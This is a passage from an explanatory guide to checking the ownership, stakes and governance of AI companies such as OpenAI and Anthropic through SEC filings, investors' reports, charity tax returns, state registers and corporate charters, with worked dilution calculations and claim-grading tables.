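If Anthropic's financial year ends in December, its first annual report is due by 31 March 2027. The company can leave information about directors and large shareholders out of that report if it files a proxy statement containing it within 120 days of the year's end, which would be by 30 April.

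A listed company that appoints a director between annual meetings must file a current report describing any arrangement under which someone else selected the director. With such a report, readers would not have had to work out who chose Liddell.

A listed company also publishes the number of votes for and against each proposal. At Anthropic, the founders' block will dominate these totals, but a reader can subtract it. Suppose all 10.04 billion Class F votes go in favor of a proposal, and the company reports 12 billion votes for and 5 billion against. Class A holders then cast 1.96 billion votes for it and 5 billion against, so the proposal passed because of the founders' votes even though most other votes opposed it.

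Amazon and Google may drop out of Anthropic's later tables of large holders even if they keep every share, because the 5% rule for those tables covers only voting classes and both companies hold nonvoting Class N shares. A reader could mistake their absence for a sale. Rijo reports from the exhibits that Amazon caps its stake at 12%, while Zinner takes a figure of 14.6% from the final prospectus. The cap may count only some of Amazon's shares or use a different total, so a reader would need to read the clause before concluding that Amazon had breached it.

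Later filings also expose the company to less liability than the registration statement did. The chief executive and the finance chief must certify each annual report, and they can go to prison if they knowingly certify a false one. But investors who sue over an annual report generally have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly, which investors who bought under a registration statement don't have to prove. When a newer proxy statement contradicts the S-1 about who sits on a committee, the membership most likely changed between the two dates. A reader can look for the change in the current reports and committee lists from the months in between.

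## Finding out who owns a company that is not listed

A listed company has to name its largest shareholders, but a private one can keep almost all of its owners' names private. Outsiders then have to rely on documents filed for other purposes. The strongest evidence comes from the financial reports of listed companies that have invested in the private one. The notices that the private company files when it raises money are weaker evidence because they name its managers but leave out most of its owners.

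### Why US registers leave owners out

Shares can change hands without any filing, so the state has no record of who holds them. The company's stock ledger is private. Some other countries publish the names of large shareholders.

In 2021 Congress created a partial substitute, the Corporate Transparency Act. It first required a wide range of businesses to tell the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, who owned and controlled them (Leddy, *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule*). Supporters hoped this would help investigators uncover abuses of shell companies, such as money laundering.

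Even in its original form, the Act would have given the public no information about a large AI developer. FinCEN's database was open to law enforcement and some banks, but not to the public. The Act also exempted companies with a US office, more than 20 full-time employees in the country and more than $5 million in yearly US revenue. Smaller companies had to name only people who owned at least 25% or had substantial control. The database might have helped investigators identify the person behind a small holding company that owned shares in an AI company.

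US companies no longer have to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. An interim rule exempted them in March 2025, and Venable's *FinCEN Finalizes a "Permanent" Corporate Transparency Act Rule* (2026) describes a final rule of 11 August 2026, effective 14 August, that keeps the same framework. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) says FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. Some foreign companies that register to do business in a US state must still report, but Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026) notes that they can leave out owners who are US persons.

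The Corporate Transparency Act is still law, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) says that reporting by US companies is "not necessarily" over. A future government could write a stricter rule, but after the deletion it would have to collect the information again.

### What listed investors report

A listed company has to describe investments that matter to its results, and its top executives certify the report. An outside accounting firm audits the yearly accounts and gives the quarterly ones a more limited review. The company also knows what it owns, so its report is better evidence of its own stake than a newspaper's estimate, but it is weaker evidence about other shareholders.

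EDGAR's full-text search finds reports that mention a private company by name. The useful passages are usually in the notes on accounting policies, investments and other income, where the company may appear under an unfamiliar name. For example, Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* (2025) quotes Microsoft's report for September 2025, which refers to OpenAI Global, LLC, an entity in OpenAI's old structure. The passage gives the amounts Microsoft had promised ($13 billion) and paid ($11.6 billion), but no ownership percentage.

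According to McKenna, who writes about corporate accounting, Microsoft first gave meaningful details of the value of its stake in OpenAI on 28 October 2025, the day OpenAI announced its restructuring. Microsoft reported owning roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. It still reported approximately 27% for the quarter ending 31 March 2026, but approximately 25% in its annual report for the year ending 30 June (Microsoft, 2026).

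All three figures are "as-converted" percentages. Private companies often give investors preferred stock that can convert into common stock, and an as-converted percentage shows what a holder would own if all of it converted. Suppose a company has 60 common shares and 40 preferred shares, each convertible into 1.5 common shares. An investor with 20 of the preferred shares holds 20% of the existing shares. After conversion, the investor would own 30 of 120 common shares, so the as-converted stake is 25%. A "diluted" percentage usually also counts shares that staff options and similar rights would create.

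An as-converted percentage doesn't show how many votes the investor has, or what the investor would receive if the company closed. Microsoft notes that its "liquidation rights and priorities differ" from its ownership interest. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement, on its structure page, that all equity holders own "the same type of traditional stock". OpenAI may mean only that every share gains equally as the company grows, and Microsoft may still have special rights if OpenAI closes or is sold. The charter should show whether the shares carry different rights.

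The way an investor accounts for its stake gives a rough indication of its influence. Microsoft uses the equity method for OpenAI, which US accounting rules mainly reserve for investors with significant influence over a company they don't control. If Microsoft controlled OpenAI, it would normally have to combine OpenAI's accounts with its own. Microsoft also calls OpenAI a related party, so it must disclose their dealings, which brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in revenue in the year to June 2026. A checker can use these facts to test a claim that Microsoft controls OpenAI, though they depend on Microsoft's own accounting judgment.

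Amazon reported its stake in Anthropic in dollars. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's report for March 2026, which valued its nonvoting preferred stock at $32.0 billion, up from $14.8 billion three months earlier. Amazon attributed $12.3 billion of this $17.2 billion increase to a higher share price.

That line also covers only part of the stake. Amazon held convertible notes too, which are loans that can turn into shares. The Next Web's *Amazon's best quarter in years* reports that some of the notes became preferred stock when Anthropic raised money, and values the whole investment at more than $70 billion, over twice the $32.0 billion on that line.

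None of this stock gives Amazon a say in electing Anthropic's board. Neither does the further $10 billion of nonvoting stock that Amazon bought between April and June, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026).

A reader looking for Google's stake in Anthropic can check the reports of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Investors can combine smaller private holdings into one total, so an investor may own part of a company that its reports don't name.

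### Does the OpenAI Foundation still hold 26%?

When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, its Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group. That stake was worth about $130 billion, which values the whole company at about $500 billion. OpenAI has since sold more shares, and each sale to other investors dilutes the Foundation's stake, because the Foundation owns the same number of shares out of a larger total.

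The more money investors add relative to the company's value, the more an existing holder's fraction shrinks. If a holder has a fraction *s* of a company worth *P* before the sale (the pre-money valuation), and investors add *I*, the holder's new fraction is *s* × *P* / (*P* + *I*). The sum *P* + *I* is the post-money valuation.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced a funding round of $110 billion at a pre-money valuation of $730 billion, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI Raises $110B, Locks in 5 GW of NVIDIA AI Capacity*. The finance site Parameter (2026) gives the round's final total as $122 billion and the post-money valuation as $852 billion. If the Foundation bought no shares in the round, its 26% stake fell to about 22.3% (26% × 730 / 852).

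OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone*, from February, supports this, putting the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion after the round. With the $110 billion announced by then, OpenAI was worth $840 billion. If the Foundation had still owned 26% of that, its stake would have been worth $218 billion, and OpenAI probably wouldn't have described that as "over $180 billion". The diluted stake would have been worth about $190 billion.

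The formula can also be checked against Microsoft's reports. The full round should have cut Microsoft's 27% stake to about 23%, but Microsoft reported approximately 27% in March and 25% in June. Some investors may not have paid yet, since companies often issue shares in stages. The reports may also lag, because Microsoft can record results from such investments up to three months late, although it has to include important events in the period when they happen.

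The fall in Microsoft's stake from 27% to 25% gives a way to estimate the Foundation's stake in June. Microsoft's total payments to OpenAI rose only from $11.8 billion to $11.9 billion between the two reports, so it probably bought few new shares, if any. If the Foundation's stake shrank in the same proportion, it was 26% × 25 / 27, or about 24%. Because the published percentages are rounded, the result could be anywhere from just under 23% to about 25.5%.

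*OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covers another round in November. At this much higher valuation, $11 billion is less than 1% of the company, so the round would have reduced the Foundation's stake by only about 0.2 percentage points.

| Basis for the estimate | Before the November round | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The whole February round diluted the Foundation | 22.3% | 22.1% |
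| The Foundation shrank in proportion to Microsoft up to June | 24.1% | 23.9% |

The Foundation therefore probably held 22% to 24% of OpenAI in late 2026, unless it had bought shares or OpenAI had issued many others, for example to employees. At the November valuation, that stake would be worth roughly $275 billion to $300 billion. Dilution doesn't reduce the Foundation's power to appoint the board, which comes from a separate class of shares.

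OpenAI's figure of 26% for the Foundation's stake was accurate for the date it gave, and public records only partly establish the current stake. A writer can say that the Foundation "held 26% in October 2025", but "holds 26%" is probably wrong.

A common mistake in this kind of arithmetic is to combine an old percentage with a new valuation. Parameter multiplied a Microsoft stake of 26.79% by $852 billion to get $228.3 billion. If that percentage dated from before the February round, Parameter should have used the pre-money valuation of $730 billion, which gives about $196 billion.

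Calculating a percentage stake from a dollar value can mislead if the value and the company's valuation have different dates. In December 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) and other reports put the Foundation's total at $167 billion. Dividing that by a company valuation of $1.25 trillion suggests a stake of about 13%. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) dates the $167 billion to 31 December 2025, before either of the two funding rounds. The total also includes $26.8 billion for rights to receive shares.

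### The Foundation's warrant

Those rights are presumably the Foundation's warrant, a contract that entitles it to more shares if their price rises far enough. OpenAI says the Foundation will receive significant additional equity if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, in 2040. The further the price is above that threshold then, the more equity the Foundation gets.

OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring called this a "valuation milestone", but its structure page refers to the price of a share. The difference matters because issuing new shares raises the company's valuation without raising the price of each share. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the valuation rose by a factor of 2.5, while the price per share, on the figures above, rose by a factor of only about 2.1. Because there are now more shares, a tenfold share price would require a valuation of nearly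 $6 trillion instead of $5 trillion.

OpenAI doesn't say how many shares the warrant covers, so outsiders can't calculate how much the Foundation might gain. The company's description fits a common type of warrant in which the holder pays no cash and receives 1 − *K*/*P* of a share for each share covered, where *K* is the target price and *P* is the final price. The Foundation would then get half a share for each one covered if the final price were double the target, and nothing if it were below the target.

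The warrant also matters to a dispute over whether the Foundation received enough. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes Mowshowitz's argument that a fair price would have left the nonprofit with more than 50% of the company, and presents OpenAI's warrant as a counterargument. Filings can show what the Foundation received, but whether that was fair depends on forecasts of OpenAI's future profits.

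### What Form D gives away

A Form D, the short notice of a private share sale, is mainly useful for showing who ran the company and how much money it had raised by the filing date.

| What the company gives | What it can leave out |
|---|---|
| Directors, executive officers and promoters | Shareholders who have none of those roles |
| Amount offered and amount sold so far | Price per share and valuation of the company |
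| Number of investors | Investors' names and what each paid |
| Type of security, such as equity or debt | Votes and other rights attached to it |

The amount sold can be checked against a company's funding announcement. If a company announced a $10 billion round but reported $4 billion sold, it might not have sold the rest yet. A new director in a later Form D can also be a lead on who invested, because large investors sometimes ask for a board seat, but the form doesn't show who chose the director.

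A missing Form D proves little, because companies can use a different legal exemption for private sales that doesn't require the form. Some do so to keep a funding round quiet.

### Who owned the OpenAI Startup Fund

Investment fund managers are an exception to the general secrecy about owners. They file a separate form with the SEC, Form ADV, which names their main owners and gives each holding as a range. Anyone can read these forms for free in the SEC's register of investment advisers. An outsider may therefore be able to learn who owns a fund's manager, but not who owns the startups the fund invests in.

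This exception mattered in the case of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which backs young AI companies. The fund began in 2021 with $175 million, and Microsoft was among the investors, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman has handed over control of OpenAI startup fund*. Hu (2024) reported in *OpenAI removes Sam Altman's ownership of its Startup Fund* that Altman owned the fund, raised its money from outside partners and made its investment decisions, although OpenAI marketed it much like a corporate venture arm. The fund's name also suggests that OpenAI owned it.

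An SEC filing of 29 March 2024 recorded that Sam Altman no longer owned or controlled the OpenAI Startup Fund. The news site Axios reported the change three days later. Ian Hathaway, a partner since the fund's launch, took over its management. The filing does not mean that OpenAI became the owner, and someone checking whether it did would need to look up the new owner by name.

OpenAI told Axios, as quoted in Quartz, that the original structure was "a temporary arrangement" and that Altman had not put his own money into the fund and did not stand to profit from it. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's reason for the arrangement was to get the fund running as quickly as possible.

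A person can own a fund's management without profiting from the fund. The general partner, the person or firm that runs a fund, usually receives a fee and a share of the profits, often 20%, but the partners can agree to pay these to someone else or to nobody. OpenAI's account is therefore possible, but only the fund's private contracts could confirm it.

| Statement | Document that would settle it | Grade |
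|---|---|---|
| Altman owned and controlled the fund until March 2024 | SEC filings | Settled by a public record |
| Altman had no financial interest in the fund | The fund's partnership agreement | Settled only by an unfiled document |
| The arrangement was always meant to be temporary | Letters or contracts from 2021 | Settled only by an unfiled document |
| Altman holds no shares in OpenAI | OpenAI Group's stock ledger | Settled only by an unfiled document |

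The last statement is about a different entity from the other three. Altman told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. The SEC filings on the fund do not contradict him, because a person can own a fund that carries OpenAI's name without owning any part of OpenAI. But they do show that "no equity in OpenAI" did not fully describe his legal ties to businesses associated with the company.

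A statement about equity also needs a date. Transformer wrote at the time of the 2025 restructuring that Altman was "reportedly" not taking shares in the new company. But a board can grant shares to a chief executive at any time, and a private company doesn't have to announce the grant.

A public share sale would make Altman's holding much easier to check. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential S-1, though CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) quotes the company's warning that a listing "may be a while". A public S-1 would have to list the shares each director and top executive beneficially owns, even if the number is zero. It might not show a passive interest in an outside fund that holds OpenAI shares, because the SEC's definition of beneficial ownership depends on the power to vote or sell the shares.

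## Reading a charity's tax returns and register entries

A charity has no owners, but it has to publish far more about its board than a private company does. The news organisation ProPublica posts the tax returns (Form 990s) of OpenAI's nonprofit on its free site, Nonprofit Explorer. Anthropic doesn't have to file Form 990s because, as Willison (2026) points out, it is a public benefit corporation and not a charity.

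### The parts to read

Most of the facts about governance are in three parts of the form and four schedules, which are attachments on particular topics. The last column shows what OpenAI reported in its IRS return for 2024.

| Part of the return | What to look for | OpenAI for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part III | Mission and main activities | A one-sentence mission, down from two sentences for 2023 |
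| Part VI | Size and independence of the board, changes to governing documents, policies | Nine voting directors, eight of them independent |
| Part VII | Directors, officers and their pay | Twelve people, including two former directors |
| Schedule J | Details of pay, including equity | Three unnamed people had equity-based pay |
| Schedule L | Loans, grants and business deals with insiders | Not attached |
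| Schedule O | Explanations of answers elsewhere | The nonprofit's change of name, among others |
| Schedule R | Related companies and dealings with them | Thirteen companies, with ownership percentages left blank |

Part VI of a charity's IRS return gives the number of voting directors at the end of the year, while Part VII also lists people who left during it. OpenAI's return for 2023 lists 13 people in Part VII but reports three voting directors in Part VI. Three directors had left by the end of May, and five more left in November, when the board briefly dismissed Altman.

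Schedule O gives a date for each departure. It lists Altman as in office until 19 November 2023, although OpenAI announced his removal on 17 November and named Mira Murati as interim chief executive. Murati isn't on the list. The formal decisions may have come after the announcement, or the return may be wrong, so a checker should compare such dates with news reports from the time.

For 2024, OpenAI counted every director except Altman as independent. Under the IRS test, independent directors can take reasonable pay for serving on the board, but not a salary as employees. These eight directors received between $53,494 and $143,702 each, about $971,000 in total. OpenAI's for-profit companies paid all of it, and the nonprofit paid none, so the directors were overseeing the companies that paid them. This is common in corporate groups, but a reader should know it before relying on the word "independent".

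OpenAI didn't attach Schedule L for either year because it answered "No" to every question that would have required it. But those questions cover the charity's own dealings, and most of OpenAI's business goes through its for-profit companies. Dealings with an insider's company also count only if insiders control more than 35% of it. If a director runs and owns 5% of a company that spends millions of dollars on OpenAI's services, the deal wouldn't have to appear on Schedule L. The "No" answers therefore don't contradict critics who say that some directors run companies that are significant customers.

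Part VI also shows who chooses the board. OpenAI reported there that the nonprofit's members elect the directors. It explained in Schedule O that the members are the directors, so no outsider has a vote.

A "Yes" to a question about whether a charity has a policy shows only that the charity claims to have it, so the explanations are more useful. For 2023, OpenAI wrote that the secretary reminded directors of the conflict-of-interest policy every year. For 2024, it described a yearly disclosure form and oversight by an audit committee. An explanation can also cast doubt on a "Yes". In both years, OpenAI answered "Yes" to having followed a written policy on joint ventures, then wrote in Schedule O that it had no written policy for joint ventures with its for-profit subsidiaries.

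The return lists Altman's 2024 pay as $65,638, plus an estimated $48,036 in other compensation, but it doesn't show whether he held equity. OpenAI reported on Schedule J that three people had received profits interests (rights to a share of a company's future profits). The form requires names and amounts, but OpenAI gave neither. The schedule also breaks down the pay of three people, not including Altman, but they aren't necessarily the three who received profits interests. For 2023, OpenAI also reported three people with profits interests but broke down the pay of only two.

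Schedule R names the entity that directly controls each related company, so a reader can trace the nonprofit's control through OpenAI GP LLC to subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and the United Kingdom. It is more reliable for companies' names than for where they are registered, because it gives "CA" as the legal home of OpenAI's US companies, including some registered in Delaware. The 2023 schedule also gives amounts for transactions within the group, including $2.4 million for assets that OpenAI Global LLC leased from the nonprofit.

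The balance sheet of OpenAI's nonprofit is a poor guide to the value of its stake in the business. The nonprofit reported total assets of $14.7 million at the end of 2024. Ten months later, OpenAI valued the nonprofit's equity in the for-profit at about $130 billion.

### Which date a return describes

Altman signed the return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, the last day allowed because the extended deadline of 15 November fell on a Saturday. The return described the board as it stood more than ten months earlier. One of the directors it listed, Lawrence Summers, resigned two days after Altman signed it.

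With the same extension, the return for 2025 was due by 16 November 2026. In December 2026, news outlets reported that the Foundation's holdings were worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, a figure that probably comes from that return.

A return can also include facts from after the year it covers. The return for 2024 uses the name OpenAI Foundation, which the nonprofit adopted on 28 October 2025. The mission statement may be just as recent. A checker should record the tax year and the date the return was signed, and treat new wording as evidence of how the charity described itself on that date.

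### Did OpenAI drop safety from its mission?

For 2023, OpenAI gave its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". For 2024, its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform humans, "benefits all of humanity". Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, drew attention to the missing word "safely" (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). He reads the changes as a signal that OpenAI now puts profits above the safety of its products.

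Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the wording in all nine returns from 2016 to 2024.

| Tax years | Wording of the mission |
|---|---|
| 2016 and 2017 | To "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit "humanity as a whole", help the world build safe AI, and share plans openly |
| 2018 and 2019 | No longer mentions sharing plans or building AI as part of a larger community |
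| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | To build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity, and to develop and deploy safe AI itself |
| 2022 and 2023 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Replaces the whole text with the sentence about AGI |

Gioino (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the word "safely" was in every earlier filing. It was in only two, though all the earlier versions mentioned "safe AI technology". The headline also overcounts the changes by one, because there were six wordings and therefore five changes.

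The returns show that the description changed, but a checker has to read the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation to find out whether its legal purpose changed too. The 2015 certificate gave the purpose as funding "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It said the technology would benefit the public and that the nonprofit would seek to make it open source "when applicable", but did not mention AGI or safety.

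OpenAI amended the certificate in April 2020. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes the new legal purpose as "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI described its mission differently on its tax returns for four more years. In the return for 2024, it removed "safely", and the mission now matches the certificate almost word for word.

Other evidence suggests that the purpose stayed the same when the form changed. Charities must report significant changes to their governing documents in Part VI, and the IRS counts a new purpose as significant. For 2024, OpenAI reported only its change of name. The California Attorney General's restructuring memorandum (2025) also keeps the mission "as currently codified" in the nonprofit's certificate.

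The quoted sentence may not be the whole purpose clause. In a press release on Delaware News (2025), Delaware's attorney general describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution of such technology". That phrase could paraphrase another part of the certificate or be the office's own interpretation. Anyone can check by buying the amended certificate from Delaware. It is also worth ordering the October 2025 amendment that changed the name, in case it changed anything else.

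The other deleted phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", wasn't in the 2015 certificate either. It contained a different limit, that the nonprofit is "not organized for the private gain of any person". Not For Private Gain quotes similar words from the amended certificate, so that limit apparently remains.

Some evidence still supports Ebrahim's interpretation. Altman signed the return less than three weeks after the restructuring, and the IRS asks for the mission that a charity's board adopted, so the new wording may reflect a deliberate decision. Willison notes that the IRS can use the statement to judge whether a charity is following its mission. But OpenAI kept "safely benefits humanity" in the description of its activities just below the new mission, in a passage about forming the SSC. Gioino also quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had rephrased the mission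 to "serve the same goal" and planned to pursue it mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

Ebrahim also argues that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if the mission doesn't mention it. This is a fair concern about the certificate, but in that case the problem dates from 2020. The concern also depends on how officials read the mission. Delaware's attorney general, who represents the nonprofit's beneficiaries (all of humanity), already treats safety as part of the mission.

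| Statement | Grade | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI removed "safely" from the mission on its tax return | Settled by a public record | True |
| The nonprofit's legal purpose changed when the form did | Settled by a public record, the certificate and its amendments | Probably false, on the parts quoted publicly |
| OpenAI made the change because it cares less about safety | Not checkable | Unknown |

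The same comparison is useful for claims about OpenAI's history. In April 2025, OpenAI told a court that its "one mission" since its founding in 2015 had been to ensure that AGI benefits all humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general the next month, OpenAI (2025) promised that its new PBC would have the same mission as the nonprofit. The aim of benefiting the public dates from 2015, but the certificate did not mention AGI until later, and OpenAI's current stated purpose does not include the commitment to seek open-source release.

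### Is the nonprofit still tax-exempt?

Gioino also wrote, mistakenly, that the 2024 return "marked the last time the company claimed tax-exempt status". The filer was the "OpenAI Foundation fka OpenAI Inc" ("fka" means "formerly known as"), a 501(c)(3) organisation with the same taxpayer number as the year before. In its restructuring announcement, OpenAI wrote that the nonprofit "remains in control" under its new name. News reports in December 2026 still described it as a charity.

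The mistake probably comes from treating OpenAI as one company. The business that became a PBC in 2025 was a separate entity that had been for-profit since 2019, so it had no charitable status to give up.

A charity that closes marks its last Form 990 as a final return and reports in Part IV that it has dissolved. OpenAI answered "No" to the question about dissolving. A charity can also lose its tax-exempt status without closing, for example by failing to file for three years in a row. The IRS has a free online search that shows whether a charity is still exempt.

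### What a state charity register adds

California's charity register has the full text of rules that a tax return only summarizes. Its file on OpenAI's nonprofit includes the *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the 2015 certificate of incorporation, the bylaws of January 2016 and the IRS letter granting tax exemption. The form names four people: Chris Clark as president and director, Jonathan Levy as secretary and treasurer, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman as directors. The signer declared under penalty of perjury that the form and attached documents were correct.

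OpenAI first received assets on 7 January 2016 and should have registered as a charity within 30 days, but the attorney general's office did not receive its form until 28 August 2017. Someone who searched the register in early 2017 would have found no entry for OpenAI, though the charity was more than a year old.

The file contains both founding documents, so a reader can check them against each other. The nonprofit "shall not have any members" under its certificate, but its bylaws make the directors its members. The certificate takes precedence, so the bylaws appear to have been flawed. The discrepancy probably made little practical difference, since the same people would decide either way, and a later amendment may have fixed it.

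The bylaws also let the members remove a director quickly. The board could make a decision in writing only if every director agreed, but the members could do so without notice and with only the number of votes they would have needed at a meeting. Because the directors were the members, a majority of them could remove a colleague from the board without warning. If this rule was still in force in November 2023, four of the six directors could have used it to remove Altman from the board without a meeting.

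OpenAI's 2016 bylaws allowed no more than seven directors, but in its return for 2020 it reported eight. Either the members had changed the limit or the board had broken it. Anyone using bylaws from a register should compare them with later returns and look for amended versions in the file.

A register file can also contain more than one description of a charity's purpose. The advocacy group Public Citizen asked California's attorney general to investigate whether OpenAI's for-profit was in effect controlling its nonprofit. It quoted the "express purpose" of advancing digital intelligence "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Those words come from the registration form, where OpenAI described its main activity. They are good evidence of what OpenAI told the state in 2017, but the legal purpose is in the certificate in the same file.

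### OpenAI's refusal to supply documents

Outsiders could once simply ask for the nonprofit's rules. Charities report in Part VI whether they make their governing documents, conflict-of-interest policy and financial statements available to the public. OpenAI answered in its *Schedule O* for 2018 that they were available on request, and gave the same answer in its 2020 return, which the data site Siviq reproduces.

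WIRED asked OpenAI for the documents in December 2023. OODA Loop's *OpenAI Quietly Scrapped a Promise to Disclose Key Documents to the Public* relays WIRED's report that OpenAI refused because its policy had changed. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI still provided financial statements on request, but that since 2022 it had followed industry practice in not giving out other internal documents.

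In its return for 2023, which Altman signed in November 2024, OpenAI changed its answer to "No documents available to the public except as required by law". It gave the same answer for 2024. If Felix's date is right, the answer for 2022 should also reflect the new policy, so a checker should read that return too.

Each answer on a return describes what the charity did in one tax year, so the refusal doesn't make the earlier returns false. OpenAI also appears to have acted legally, since federal law requires a charity to show the public its application for tax exemption and its returns, but not its current bylaws or conflict-of-interest policy.

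The application can still be useful because charities attach their founding documents to it. OpenAI applied in September 2016, and The Peninsula's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that the application listed a $10 million loan from Altman. The application can show how the nonprofit started, but not which bylaws or conflict-of-interest rules apply to its directors today.

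## Checking nonprofit control and a safety committee at OpenAI

OpenAI says that its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company, OpenAI Group PBC, and that a safety committee can stop the company from releasing a model. Both claims rest on commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025. Readers can check most of the first claim in the company's charter, but the second depends mainly on two unpublished documents.

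Delaware approved OpenAI's 30-page charter at 8:07 a.m. on 28 October 2025, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*, a company-formation firm's blog post. The charter is easy to get. The state charges $68 for a plain copy and $110 for a certified one, and Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) links to a free copy and shows where to find the three passages that matter most here. Article III contains the mission and the rule on safety decisions, Article IV the Foundation's consent rights, and Article V the rules for removing directors.

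The "OpenAI Charter" is a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018, and its name can be confused with the company's certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general that the new company would publish these principles and use them. But *Not For Private Gain* points out that the promise is not in the certificate of incorporation, and that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

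### Who appoints and removes the directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through its Class N stock. Under the memorandum OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General, the Foundation's board has the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors for as long as the Foundation holds that stock. The board can also remove directors, but the memorandum does not describe that power as "sole", so a checker should see whether the charter lets anyone else remove them.

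Stockholders can also remove a director by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain's reading of Article V, although stockholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Transformer missed this when it reported that the Foundation had the sole power to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI is more careful on its structure page, where it writes that the Foundation "can replace directors at any time", which is true even if others can remove them too.

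Investors would find it hard to reach the two-thirds vote needed to use this power. The figures here assume that every share carries one vote, which a checker would need to confirm in the charter, and that everyone votes. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation had 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27% and everyone else 47%. If the Foundation opposed a removal, passing it would have taken 90% of the remaining votes, which was impossible without Microsoft. In mid-2026, the Foundation had about 24% and Microsoft 25%, so a removal would take about 88% of the remaining votes and still need Microsoft's support. But the Foundation can't block a removal by itself, since that takes more than a third of the votes.

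The limit of one third slows investors down further. OpenAI Group appears to have nine directors, so investors could remove only three in a year and would need a second year to remove a majority of five. The Foundation would choose all the replacements. Not For Private Gain still warns that investors could remove individual directors who seem too devoted to the mission. Even if never used, this power might make a director more cautious about upsetting large investors.

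The Foundation could also give up its control voluntarily, because the memorandum lets its board decide whether to part with the Class N stock. A claim that the Foundation "will always control" OpenAI is therefore stronger than anything OpenAI has promised.

### Changes that need the Foundation's consent

While it holds the Class N stock, the Foundation must also approve in writing before OpenAI Group can:

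- amend its corporate governance guidelines
- amend the article of its charter that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets, or enter a similar deal
- issue more Class N stock
- create or issue other stock that can vote in the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B common stock
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder disproportionately

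The exceptions in the second-to-last item let OpenAI Group authorise more Class B stock, and issue it to pay for acquisitions, without asking the Foundation. They would be unnecessary if Class B holders could never vote for directors. Perhaps Class B holders gain that vote if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock; the charter's terms for Class B should show whether they do. The final item covers only changes that hurt the Class N holder more than others, so a change that weakened every class equally might not need consent under it.

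The list doesn't include ordinary business decisions, so OpenAI Group doesn't need the Foundation's consent under these provisions to choose a chief executive, borrow money or sign a contract with a large customer. Before the restructuring, the nonprofit had what Not For Private Gain calls management-level control, meaning it was responsible for running the whole business. It had also kept the right to govern AGI, a right Altman described to a US Senate committee in 2023. It now has no special right over AGI beyond its powers over directors and safety.

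OpenAI told California's attorney general in May 2025 that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise". The charter supports this if control means choosing the directors, but in the restructuring the nonprofit gave up much of its power to direct the business.

The attorneys general get advance notice of some of these changes. The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The attorney general's office can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum gives the office no veto, but 21 days may be enough time to go to court.

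Not For Private Gain (2026) reported in September that OpenAI Group had not amended its charter since the restructuring. Anyone relying on the 2025 text should check Delaware's filing history for later amendments.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

The Foundation's power to replace OpenAI Group's directors is a check on the company only if the Foundation's directors might use it. Most of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board, so they would have to replace themselves.

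| Date | Foundation directors | On both boards | On the Foundation's board only |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | 8 | 7 | Zico Kolter |
| July 2026 | 10 | 9 | Zico Kolter |
| From 9 September 2026 | 11 | 9 | Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano |

The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards. If all eleven Foundation directors voted, a motion to dismiss one of the company's directors would need six votes. The other nine Foundation directors, including Altman, also sit on the company's board, so Kolter and Christiano would have to persuade four of them.

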